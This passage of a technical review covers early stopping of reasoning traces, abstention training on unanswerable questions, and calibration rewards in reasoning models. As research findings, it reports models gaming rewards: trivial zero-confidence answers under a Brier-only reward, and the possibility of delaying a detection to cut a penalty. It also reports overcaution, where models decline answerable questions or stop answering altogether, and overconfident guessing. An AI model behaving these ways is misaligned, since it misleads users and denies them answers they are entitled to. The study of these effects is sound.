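| PUMA | 60.2%, −36% | 64.7%, −20% | 82.5%, −28% |

On the Llama model, PUMA cut token use by 20%, while Dynasor and DEER increased it because generating trial answers took more tokens than stopping early saved. With Qwen3-30B, Answer Convergence removed more than 90% of the tokens on both AIME sets but solved none of the problems, compared with 83% for full reasoning.

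PUMA's small gains in average accuracy come mostly from the AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each, so the gains are somewhat uncertain. On the much larger OlympiadBench, PUMA lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 2.7 points in these three models.

### How close the methods come to hindsight

Besides the tokens that hindsight could save, Guan and colleagues calculated the accuracy it could add. Their six models averaged 72.3% accuracy with full reasoning. Choosing the best stopping point for each trace would raise that to about 81% with 59% of the tokens. Setting the best token limit for each question would give 76%, and choosing only between full reasoning and none would give 73%.

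They then tested one published method of each kind. ThinkSwitcher predicts from the question whether reasoning will help, and Predictive Scheduling predicts how many tokens the question needs. ThinkBrake, the early-exit method, compares the probability of the end-of-thinking marker with that of the most likely other token at each step boundary, and stops the reasoning when the two are close enough.

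All three did worse than the best decisions of their kind made with hindsight. Guan and colleagues plot the gaps but don't summarize them in a single number. Their token counts also leave out the compute needed to calculate the signals, so the gaps are larger in practice. Part of the gap can't be closed, because the hindsight decisions also benefit from trial answers that were right by luck.

The test included only one early-exit method, so it can't show which early-exit method is best. The other evidence comes from developers testing their own methods. DTSR and PUMA each did better than DEER overall. TERMINATOR had the best trade-off between accuracy and length in 14 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with methods that included DEER, Dynasor and thought calibration. None of these tests compares EAT, TERMINATOR, DTSR and PUMA with one another.

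Nagle and colleagues also found TERMINATOR close to a hindsight optimum, but they defined that optimum as the point where the model's own final answer first appears. This is an easier target than Guan and colleagues' optimum, which also counts the accuracy gained by stopping before the model abandons a right answer.

### Reasoning that continues in the answer

Closing a model's thinking section doesn't always end its reasoning. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) used DEER and Dynasor to stop four models early. Some of the models kept reasoning in the answer, then produced a second end-of-thinking marker before answering properly. The table shows how often this happened, averaged over five benchmarks.

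| Model | With DEER | With Dynasor |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

The two 14-billion-parameter models differ greatly, so size alone can't explain the behaviour. On MATH-500, Koh and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B never produced a second marker when it had ended its own reasoning, but produced one about 40% of the time when DEER had removed at least 90% of the trace.

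The extra text looks like the reasoning that early exit was supposed to remove. On AIME problems where this happened with DEER, the same model wrote a median of 4,674 tokens before the second marker, including 22 uses of "Wait", and 463 tokens after it. Counting only the thinking section would treat those 4,674 tokens as saved.

Skipping the thinking section can have a similar result. When Tan and colleagues closed the section before R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had written anything in it, the model still got 60% of AIME 2025 problems right, but it used 13,933 tokens per problem, 25% more than with normal thinking. It presumably reasoned in the answer instead.

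Koh and colleagues suspected that the models gave too little attention to the inserted marker. To test this, they increased the attention that later tokens gave to it. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had originally continued reasoning after the marker on 99 MATH-500 problems. With the added attention, it did so on only 19% of them, and answers shrank from 1,678 tokens to 777. But accuracy on those 99 problems fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. Much of the continued reasoning was evidently useful, and DEER had stopped those traces too soon. Accuracy on the other problems rose, so the overall score hardly changed.

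### Having the information and acting on it

Early-exit methods show that a model can have the information it needs to stop reasoning and still continue. A linear probe on a model's activations can predict whether its answer will change, and with DTSR, Qwen3 can give its own reasoning the highest score at a point where it would otherwise have kept writing. The probe is weaker evidence because it can detect information that the model doesn't use. The model produces DTSR's scores without extra training, although they work best when requested in a separate prompt.

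Training can build some of this stopping behaviour into the model. Min and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on PUMA's stopping points and then tested it without PUMA. In the DPO version, they labelled the shortened trace as preferred over the full one when both led to a right answer. Token use fell by 49% and average accuracy rose from 63.0% to 64.1%, but accuracy on GPQA fell from 49.0% to 45.0%.

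They also trained the model using GRPO, with a reward for correctness and bonuses for brevity:

| Training | Average accuracy | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | – |
| Ordinary GRPO | 65.8% | +3% |
| GRPO with brevity bonuses, fixed stopping points | 63.2% | −37% |
| GRPO with brevity bonuses, PUMA's stopping points | 67.0% | −35% |

Both versions with brevity bonuses saved about the same number of tokens, so PUMA's choice of stopping points doesn't explain the saving. That choice may explain the higher accuracy, but most of that difference comes from three AIME problems.

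Honesty or calibration training could save compute in a similar way if it taught a model to act on what it can already detect about its own progress. Early exit already saves tokens without any alignment training, so researchers would need to compare the trained model with the original model plus early exit to show that the alignment objective added something. Early exit can end a hopeless trace, but the model must still give an answer, and the stopping rule doesn't teach it to admit that it doesn't have one.

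## Training for honesty: admitting that a question cannot be answered

Some questions cannot be answered because they leave out a necessary fact. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a dog is prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and its owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. An honest model abstains by pointing out that the weight is missing instead of guessing it. Such a response can be very short, so honesty training is most likely to save compute on questions like this.

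### Long traces about questions with no answer

Reasoning models that haven't been trained to admit that a question cannot be answered do the opposite. For *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), Fan, Li and colleagues removed a necessary premise from mathematics problems that each had exactly one answer. They altered 582 grade-school problems from GSM8K this way and checked by hand that none could still be solved. The table compares average response length on the original and altered problems.

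| Model | Tokens, original | Tokens, premise missing | Abstained when premise missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning trace) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning trace) | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models wrote 2.4 to 4.4 times as much when a question was missing a premise, while the two non-reasoning models wrote slightly less. All the reasoning models except o1 also abstained less often than the non-reasoning models. Asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 generated thousands of tokens and answered 2.

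The models often seemed to detect the problem early. Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to check each paragraph of the traces for doubt about whether the question had a solution. Such doubt appeared in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces, on average in the second of about 54 paragraphs. The model then reread the question, proposed interpretations of what the user meant, cast doubt on them, and in most cases gave an answer anyway.

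These early doubts are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, because reasoning models also produce doubts about questions that can be answered. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave their judge model the reasoning traces as well as the final answers, it detected more abstentions, but more of them were on answerable questions.

AbstentionBench covers a wider range of questions, including questions with false premises, outdated facts or no agreed answer, drawn from 20 datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science. Raising one reasoning model's budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better at abstaining, and its abstention got worse on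 one dataset.

They also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO, a form of preference training, mostly increased abstention, though not on questions with missing context. Reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers then reduced it. These results come from only one family of models.

Models can also learn this habit from another model's responses. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a small chat model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas. The model then wrote much longer responses to GSM8K problems, especially those with a missing premise, and abstained less often.

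All the models in these two studies date from early 2025 or before, but the problem persisted. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), Gu, Li and colleagues tested open and closed models that did well on answerable questions but abstained on only 19–41% of questions with missing information.

### Paying for "I don't know"

A correctness-only reward gives a model nothing for either a wrong answer or abstaining, so a guess can only help. Instructions don't easily stop models from guessing. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), Mohamadi, Wang and Li told 11 leading models that they could answer "I don't know" and that the penalty for a wrong answer would be up to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong.

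Mohamadi and colleagues then changed the reward used in training:

r = +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", −λ for a wrong answer

If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with λ = 10, when it is more than 91% likely.

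Copies of Qwen3.5-4B were trained with different penalties (λ) for wrong answers and tested on the harder problems in the MATH dataset. With no penalty, the model got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. With λ = 1, it got 6.3% wrong, a reduction of nearly half, while the share it got right fell by only one percentage point, to 87.6%. With λ = 10, it got only 2.8% wrong, but it abstained on 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a model trained with λ = 20 stopped answering altogether. A model like that could use very little compute, so compute savings from honesty training mean little unless the model is also tested on questions it should answer.

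A model's "I don't know" can also help decide which problems get more compute. Mohamadi and colleagues sent each problem to the most cautious copy first and passed it to a bolder one only if the first abstained. This got 90.0% of the MATH problems right with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the copy with no penalty got 91.1% right, but used about ten times as many queries.

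That comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, since a vote among fewer answers might also reach 90%. A single query to the copy with no penalty gets 88.6%, so the chain of models uses 58% more queries to gain 1.4 points. The number of queries is also only a rough measure of compute, because a response that ends in "I don't know" may be longer or shorter than one that ends in an answer.

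Rewarding a model for abstaining does not always teach it to abstain. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, found that GRPO struggled on problems with long chains of deduction, half of which had a broken link. One reason is that the model learns nothing from a problem when all its sampled answers are wrong. Their method, ANCHOR, adds a known correct trace to each group of sampled answers, so there is always a correct one to compare with the rest.

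The MATH problems all have answers, so a model may have to work on one for some time before finding that it can't solve it. But a model can in principle spot a missing premise by reading the question carefully.

### Judging the question before solving it

Gu and colleagues built their method around the difference between failing to detect that information is missing and detecting it but answering anyway. Before training, Qwen3-30B-Thinking detected missing information in 53% of unanswerable questions but abstained on only 21%.

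The Judge-Then-Solve method has the model decide at the start of its reasoning trace whether the question can be answered. The model lists the given information and what it needs to find, checks whether anything essential is missing, and writes ANSWERABLE or UNANSWERABLE. If it writes UNANSWERABLE, it must close the thinking section at once and abstain. Otherwise, it goes on to solve the problem.

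Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on 1,091 examples of this format, written by GPT-5.2. GRPO follows, with a reward made of four parts:

R = format + consistency + task + length

The format part is 1 if the trace follows the rules above. The consistency part is 1 if the final response agrees with the judgement. The task part applies only when both are 1. It is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention, 0 for a wrong or unsupported answer, and −1 for abstaining on an answerable question.

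The length part ranges from −0.1 to +0.1 and applies only to failures. It favours shorter responses when the model answers an unanswerable question and longer ones when it fails an answerable question. The table gives the total for responses in the correct format.

| Question | Response | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | Judges it unanswerable and abstains | 3 |
| Unanswerable | Judges it answerable and answers | 1.9 to 2.1 |
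| Unanswerable | Judges it unanswerable but answers anyway | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Answerable | Judges it answerable and gets it right | 3 |
| Answerable | Judges it answerable and gets it wrong | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| Answerable | Judges it unanswerable and abstains | 0.9 to 1.1 |

The length part of the reward is small, but GRPO magnifies its effect when all the sampled responses to a question make the same mistake. If they all answer an unanswerable question, training favours the responses that give the unsupported answer sooner.

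Gu and colleagues trained two models on Fan and colleagues' missing-premise problems and their answerable counterparts. They tested the models on held-out problems of the same kind and on parts of AbstentionBench, including medical questions. For comparison, they trained copies with "plain" abstention training, which has no judgement step and uses only the task reward. They also prompted the untrained model to check for missing information and, if nothing was missing, to answer in as few tokens as possible. The table shows abstention rates and average response lengths on unanswerable questions.

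| Version | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.6%, 2,606 tokens | 21.1%, 2,839 tokens |
| Prompt only | 52.7%, 715 tokens | 65.8%, 960 tokens |
| Plain abstention training | 52.7%, 1,765 tokens | 63.6%, 1,200 tokens |
| Plain training with warm-up examples and length reward | 61.1%, 800 tokens | 69.2%, 437 tokens |
| Judge-Then-Solve without length reward | 79.7%, 522 tokens | 67.7%, 694 tokens |
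| Full Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5%, 349 tokens | 72.4%, 343 tokens |

Every trained version abstained more often than the untrained model and used fewer tokens. Training therefore improved both honesty and token use on these questions, so the direction of the effect is clear without comparing the models at equal accuracy. But the prompt did at least as well as plain training on both models, used fewer tokens, and required no training.

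The full method almost eliminated the failure it was designed to fix. When the models detected missing information, they abstained more than 99% of the time. Most of the remaining failures were failures to detect it, which still affected 27% of the unanswerable questions for Qwen3. The judgement step hardly improved Qwen3's detection rate, which was 72.8% with the prompt alone and 72.9% with the full method.

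### The cost on answerable questions

Most questions that people ask do have answers, and here the results are less favourable. Gu and colleagues report that full Judge-Then-Solve lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 86.8% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3. The real loss was probably larger, because these figures seem to count only the questions that the model chose to answer. One intermediate version of Qwen3 answered 76.8% of questions but had a reported accuracy of 89.0%, which would otherwise be impossible. Multiplying the share answered by the reported accuracy gives a rough estimate of right answers out of all answerable questions:

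| Version | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 92%, 1,687 tokens | 98%, 2,659 tokens |
| Prompt only | 89%, 1,047 tokens | 93%, 1,440 tokens |
| Plain abstention training | 90%, 1,770 tokens | 95%, 1,694 tokens |
| Judge-Then-Solve without length reward | 82%, 1,573 tokens | 91%, 1,658 tokens |
| Full Judge-Then-Solve | 80%, 845 tokens | 88%, 810 tokens |

By this estimate, the full method lost about 12 points on one model and 9 on the other, partly because the models declined questions they could have answered.

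Gu and colleagues argue that the full method is still more efficient because it gives more correct answers per 1,000 tokens. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the figure rises from 0.54 to 1.03. But a large enough cut in length can offset any loss of accuracy in this ratio, so it is not a matched-accuracy comparison. A model that answered each four-option question with a random letter, using ten tokens, would be right 25% of the time and score 25 correct answers per 1,000 tokens, far more than any version here. A fair test would measure how many tokens the untrained model needs to get 80% of the questions right. It might need fewer than 845, since the prompted version got 89% right with 1,047.

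Plain training, which lost only about two points, shortened Qwen3's answers to answerable questions by 36% but lengthened R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's by 5%. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, training cut 841 tokens per unanswerable question and added 82 per answerable one, so it would reduce total compute only if more than about 9% of questions were unanswerable. The exact threshold is uncertain because Gu and colleagues trained each version only once.

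Although the length reward never favours a shorter response to an answerable question, adding it to Judge-Then-Solve halved the length of those responses in both models. Brevity seems to have spread from the questions where training rewarded it, just as hesitation spreads from hard questions to easy ones.

### Hard mathematics

Plain abstention training also changed how the models worked on very difficult problems that had answers. Gu and colleagues tested the models on 450 olympiad-level mathematics problems from Omni-Math, with eight attempts at each.

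| | Qwen3-30B-Thinking | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in at least one of eight attempts | 86.4% → 86.9% | 76.7% → 77.8% |
| Average response length | 44,000 → 34,800 tokens | 25,300 → 24,400 tokens |
| Unproductive hesitation | −40% | −28% |

One model solved two more problems and the other solved five more. These gains are negligible, so this is close to a comparison at matched accuracy, and Qwen3 used 21% fewer tokens. The solutions also contained less circular self-doubt, according to a language model that read one solution to each problem.

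The result is hard to interpret for two reasons. The model got credit for a problem if it solved it at least once in eight attempts, so its score could stay the same even if fewer individual attempts were correct. The experiment also had no control model trained for the same number of steps on ordinary answerable problems. In the experiments by He and colleagues described earlier, training that rewarded only correct answers, under a token limit, shortened smaller Qwen3 models' answers by 22–30%. Almost any further reinforcement learning could therefore have produced the 21% reduction, even if the honesty training contributed nothing.

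### Penalizing only what follows the discovery

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) first compares reasoning models with people. The researchers gave mathematics and common-sense questions, half of them unanswerable, to 126 participants, 83 of whom passed the attention checks. The participants took about as long over the unanswerable questions as the answerable ones. Reasoning models wrote at least as much on the unanswerable questions as on the answerable ones, and probably more, and all seven models tested were worse than people at recognizing the unanswerable ones. The models usually first mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of the trace.

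Their reward, called SURE, penalizes the reasoning after that point:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × acc − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Here acc is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A separate language model finds k. If it finds no such sentence in the first 1,000 tokens, the penalty is zero.

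Suppose a model notices the gap at sentence 10 and abstains after 40 sentences. The penalty is 0.5 × 30/40, so the reward is 0.625. If it abstains after 12 sentences instead, the reward rises to 0.917. A model that never mentions the gap and makes up an answer gets 0.5, only 0.125 less than the model that abstains after 40 sentences.

A model can game this formula by mentioning the missing information later. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that the traces became shorter while the first mention stayed in about the same place or moved earlier. The penalty also applies when a model briefly checks whether an answerable question lacks information and then solves it, so it could discourage useful checks.

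They trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Two other rewards served as controls. One depended only on accuracy, which included justified abstention, and the other added a fixed penalty for each token beyond a minimum length. The table shows average trace lengths and the change in accuracy on answerable questions.

| Training | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Change in answering accuracy |
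|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |
| Accuracy with length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 points |

All three rewards increased abstention on unanswerable questions. The paper's abstract gives an average gain of 14.7% where it describes SURE, while a passage about all three rewards gives 17.5 points. The lower figure is probably SURE's result and the higher one the average of the three. This fits the smaller models' results on AbstentionBench, where abstention on questions that were neither subjective nor based on false premises rose from 69% to 77% with SURE, 84% with the length penalty and 85% with accuracy-only training.

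On grade-school mathematics, accuracy-only training did better than SURE on both abstention and answering for three of the four models. The lead was negligible for Qwen3-4B, but on abstention it was 7 and 11 points for the other two. SURE, however, achieved most of the benefit with about half the tokens. Models trained with SURE could also still reason longer when a prompt stressed that the task was important. They added 354 tokens on unanswerable questions, compared with 103 for models trained with the length penalty.

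For one of the models, Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that SURE training worked better than an early-exit method, which ends the trace when a probe of the model's activations predicts that the question is unanswerable. With early exit, the model correctly abstained on 79% of unanswerable questions, the same as the untrained model, compared with 83% after SURE training. Early exit also made the model decline 33% of answerable questions, compared with 18% after SURE training.

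### How much of the saving comes from honesty

Training that rewarded abstention but not brevity gives the cleanest estimates. It cut output on unanswerable questions by 58% for Gu and colleagues' Qwen3 and 32% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, but by only 7% in Tsvilodub and colleagues' accuracy-only training.

The prompts probably explain much of this difference. Tsvilodub and colleagues told every model, including the untrained ones, that information might be missing and that it should stop reasoning as soon as it found a gap. Gu and colleagues' untrained models had no such instruction, and when they did get a similar one, their output fell by 66–73%. Honesty training and a good prompt seem to remove much the same unnecessary reasoning, so training saves little when the prompt is already good.

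Even the larger estimates may not be due to honesty alone. Gu and colleagues write in their main text that plain training uses only the task reward, but in their appendix they mention a small length bonus or penalty for some failed responses. Their results tables list a separate version of plain training "with length", which suggests that the plain version does use only the task reward.

Without its length reward, Judge-Then-Solve still achieved 92% of the full method's saving on one model's unanswerable questions and 86% on the other's. Honesty may not have produced those savings, because other parts of the training also favored short responses. The format reward requires the model to stop thinking immediately after writing UNANSWERABLE, which is in effect a strict limit on length. The warm-up examples also showed the model short abstentions. And Gu and colleagues limited responses in Judge-Then-Solve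 training to 8,192 tokens, compared with 16,384 in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's plain training.

In SURE, rewarding honest abstention saved 91 tokens per unanswerable question. Adding a penalty for reasoning after the model had identified the question as unanswerable saved another 579, about 86% of the total saving. A plain length penalty saved far more tokens but reduced accuracy more.

That larger loss of accuracy doesn't establish that brevity does less harm when the reward ties it to honesty, because the two sets of models produced traces of very different lengths. A milder length penalty that left traces at about 600 tokens might have reduced accuracy no more than SURE did. Neither group trained a model with a length penalty but no reward for abstaining, which would show how much that reward adds.

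Honesty training rewards a short abstention as a correct response, so the model can stop without answering. Some pressure towards brevity then makes it abstain promptly.

### Honesty that adds output

Other kinds of honesty make a model write more. The judgement step in Judge-Then-Solve is a small example, since the model has to write it even when the question is answerable. In Gu and colleagues' example about a shared pizza, this step takes about 85 words. Without the length reward, the gated models still used slightly fewer tokens on answerable questions than the plainly trained ones, perhaps because the warm-up examples had shortened the rest of the trace.

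If a model reported its own faults after answering, such as a shortcut it took or an instruction it ignored, the added tokens would be harder to offset because the report would come too late to shorten the work. A 200-token report would add 7% to a 3,000-token response but 57% to a 350-token abstention.

Such a report could still save compute by making some later checks unnecessary. If a developer normally has a second model check every answer, using 2,000 tokens each time, a 200-token report on each answer saves as many tokens as it uses once it eliminates one check in ten. The developer could skip those checks only if the reports were reliable enough to act on, and neither Gu and colleagues nor Tsvilodub and colleagues trained or tested models on reporting faults of this kind.

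## Training for calibration: stated confidence and when to stop

Abstention shows a user only whether the model will answer. A calibrated model also gives a confidence level that matches its accuracy, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A system could use that confidence level to decide whether a question needs more compute.

### Why a correctness-only reward leads to confident guessing

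A correctness-only reward encourages guessing, since a wrong answer scores no lower than abstaining. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence. A guess with a 30% chance of being right gets the same reward whether the model calls it 30% likely or certain, so training doesn't correct the overconfidence most models start with.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining information from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two-thirds of the training questions. After training with a correctness-only reward, the model answered 63.0% of test questions correctly but gave nearly all its answers a confidence above 90%.

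They report the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sort answers into ten bins by stated confidence, then average the gaps between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. The model's error was 0.37, which is what a model with 63% accuracy gets if it always claims to be certain. On six other question sets, its accuracy was 53.9% and its calibration error was 0.46, again the same as constant certainty. The base model's error on those sets was 0.40, so training had made calibration worse on unfamiliar tasks.

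### A reward for stating the true chance

Damani and colleagues' alternative, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer. The reward is

r = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the rewards for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
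|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The average reward is highest when the model states 0.6, the true chance. For any true chance p and stated confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)², which is greatest when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring method with this property a proper scoring rule. The squared penalty used here is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting.

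At the best q, the average reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the correctness term, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get a perfect score of 0, while an honest answer at 60% confidence would average −0.24. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

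Some proper scoring rules fail even with the correctness term. The logarithmic score, for example, has no limit on its penalty. An honest answer with a 20% chance of being right averages about −0.30, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence does better. In a toy task where the model had to predict the next draw from five options, a model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer nearly every time, while one trained with the Brier score made valid predictions and got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not collapse, but it was slightly less accurate than the one trained with the Brier score.

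RLCR reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, with accuracy of 62.1% compared with 63.0%. In a separate mathematics experiment, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy was almost unchanged (72.7% compared with 72.9%). On the six question sets that the HotpotQA models had not trained on, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large.

### What the confidence figure costs

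RLCR makes the model write more because the model writes an analysis of where its answer might be wrong before it states its confidence. Damani and colleagues measured output length with and without this analysis, for both rewards.

| Version | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Tokens, HotpotQA | Tokens, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 92 | 142 |
| Correctness only, prompted to write an analysis | 62.3% | 0.34 | 224 | 221 |
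| RLCR, prompted to skip the analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 113 | 179 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 249 | 300 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR used 2.7 times as many tokens as correctness-only training for about the same accuracy. By Leike's definition, that is an alignment tax of at least 171%. Most of the extra tokens come from the analysis, since just prompting the correctness-only model to write one added 132 tokens. Skipping the analysis reduces the tax to about 23% and keeps most of the improvement in calibration, so most of that improvement comes from the reward.

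These percentages are high partly because the outputs are short. An analysis of about 136 tokens would add less than 1.5% to a 10,000-token trace if it stayed that length. It might be longer, though, because RLCR's outputs grew gradually during training as the analyses improved.

Later work found a different drawback, lower accuracy. Lee and Lee (*RL-ARC*, 2026) and Wang, Zuo and colleagues (*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, 2026) trained several models on mathematics with both rewards. The table gives averages over their mathematics benchmarks.

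| Source and starting model | Accuracy, correctness only → RLCR | Calibration error, correctness only → RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee, R1-distilled Llama-8B | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 |
| Wang and colleagues, R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 62.1% → 61.0% | 0.13 → 0.19 |

The calibration figures in the last row aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues used the model's stated confidence for RLCR but a probe of its activations for correctness-only training. The accuracy figures are comparable, and RLCR lowered accuracy in all four cases. The proof shows which outputs earn the highest reward but not that training will find them, so the lower accuracy doesn't contradict it. Varying the weight of the calibration term mostly traded accuracy for calibration.

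The distilled Llama lost more than seven points of accuracy and would need extra compute to recover them, if it could recover them at all. Lee and Lee recovered more than half the loss by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Their reward penalizes a gap between the two when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Accuracy rose to 56.7% and the calibration error fell to 0.25.

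### Spending more samples when confidence is low

Compute can be saved when a system samples several answers to each question. Majority voting, for instance, generates a fixed number of answers and takes the most common one, so it samples as many answers for a trivial sum as for an olympiad problem.

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, train a model to state its confidence and then use the figure to decide when to stop sampling. Their training method, C3RL, uses a confidence scale from 1 to 10 and adds up three rewards:

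- 1 point for a right answer.
- 0.1 points if the model is right with a confidence above 5 or wrong with a confidence of 5 or less, and −0.1 otherwise.
- 0.5 points for solving a question that the starting model failed ten times out of ten, and −0.5 for failing one that it solved ten times out of ten.

The second reward is not a strictly proper scoring rule. A right answer earns the same reward at confidence 6 as at confidence 10, so the model learns which side of the threshold to choose but has no direct incentive to choose the exact number. It still worked about as well as RLCR in Yang and colleagues' tests. On questions like those in training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a calibration error of 0.076 with C3RL, 0.109 with RLCR and 0.285 with correctness-only training. Accuracy was 64.4%, 65.1% and 66.6%, respectively. C3RL's confidence figures were more spread out than RLCR's,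 which clustered at the two ends of the scale.

The sampling rule divides each confidence figure by 10 and adds up the results for each distinct answer. Let c₁ be the total for the leading answer and c₂ the total for the runner-up. The rule computes

P = ∫₀^½ x^c₂ (1 − x)^c₁ dx / ∫₀¹ x^c₂ (1 − x)^c₁ dx

and stops once P reaches a threshold. P is an estimate of how likely the leading answer is to stay ahead of the runner-up. If every sample so far agrees, c₂ is zero and the formula reduces to

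P = 1 − 2^−(c + 1)

where c is the total confidence. The table follows this case with a threshold of 0.95.

| Samples, all agreeing | P at confidence 0.9 each | P at confidence 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.732 | 0.646 |
| 2 | 0.856 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.923 | 0.823 |
| 4 | 0.959, stop | 0.875 |
| 5 | – | 0.912 |
| 6 | – | 0.938 |
| 7 | – | 0.956, stop |

Four samples are enough at a confidence of 0.9, while seven are needed at 0.5.

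An older rule, Adaptive-Consistency, uses only agreement among samples. With the same formula, it in effect counts every sample at full confidence, so it would also stop after four. Adding confidence therefore can't make the rule stop sooner at a given threshold when all the samples agree, but it can when they disagree. Suppose six samples give one answer at full confidence and two give another at 0.5. Counting answers gives 0.910, so sampling continues, but weighting them by confidence gives 0.965, so sampling stops. Confidence may also be informative enough that a lower threshold gives the same accuracy.

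### What the twelvefold saving is measured against

Yang and colleagues report that their rule reduces the inference budget by up to 12.33 times compared with majority voting over 64 samples per question. They adjusted the thresholds so that each method matched that baseline's accuracy. All three methods used the model trained with C3RL.

| Questions | Majority voting | Agreement only | Confidence rule | Accuracy |
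|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in training | 64 samples | 13.7 | 10.9 | 67.3–67.5% |
| Other text questions | 64 samples | 12.9 | 5.2 | 78.1–78.2% |
| Questions with images | 64 samples | 15.2 | 7.1 | 57.8–57.9% |

The comparison matches accuracy, but its baseline of 64 samples for every question is excessive. On the text questions, agreement alone cuts the number of samples about fivefold, and confidence cuts the remainder by 60%. On questions like those in training, confidence saves only 20% more than agreement. Its advantage over agreement was also small when the limit was below eight samples. Because the researchers chose each threshold after seeing which one matched the target accuracy, a user who has to set it in advance may save less.

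The rule still uses about five times as many samples as answering once. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the question. Yang and colleagues split the text questions into those where the rule stopped within four samples and those where it continued. Going up to 64 samples changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points in the first group but raised it from 49.0% to 54.5% in the second.

Confidence helped the starting model much less, so C3RL training seems to matter. But that comparison can't isolate the effect of calibration, because C3RL also trains the model to get more answers right. A model trained only for correctness would have been a better control.

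### Calibration and ranking

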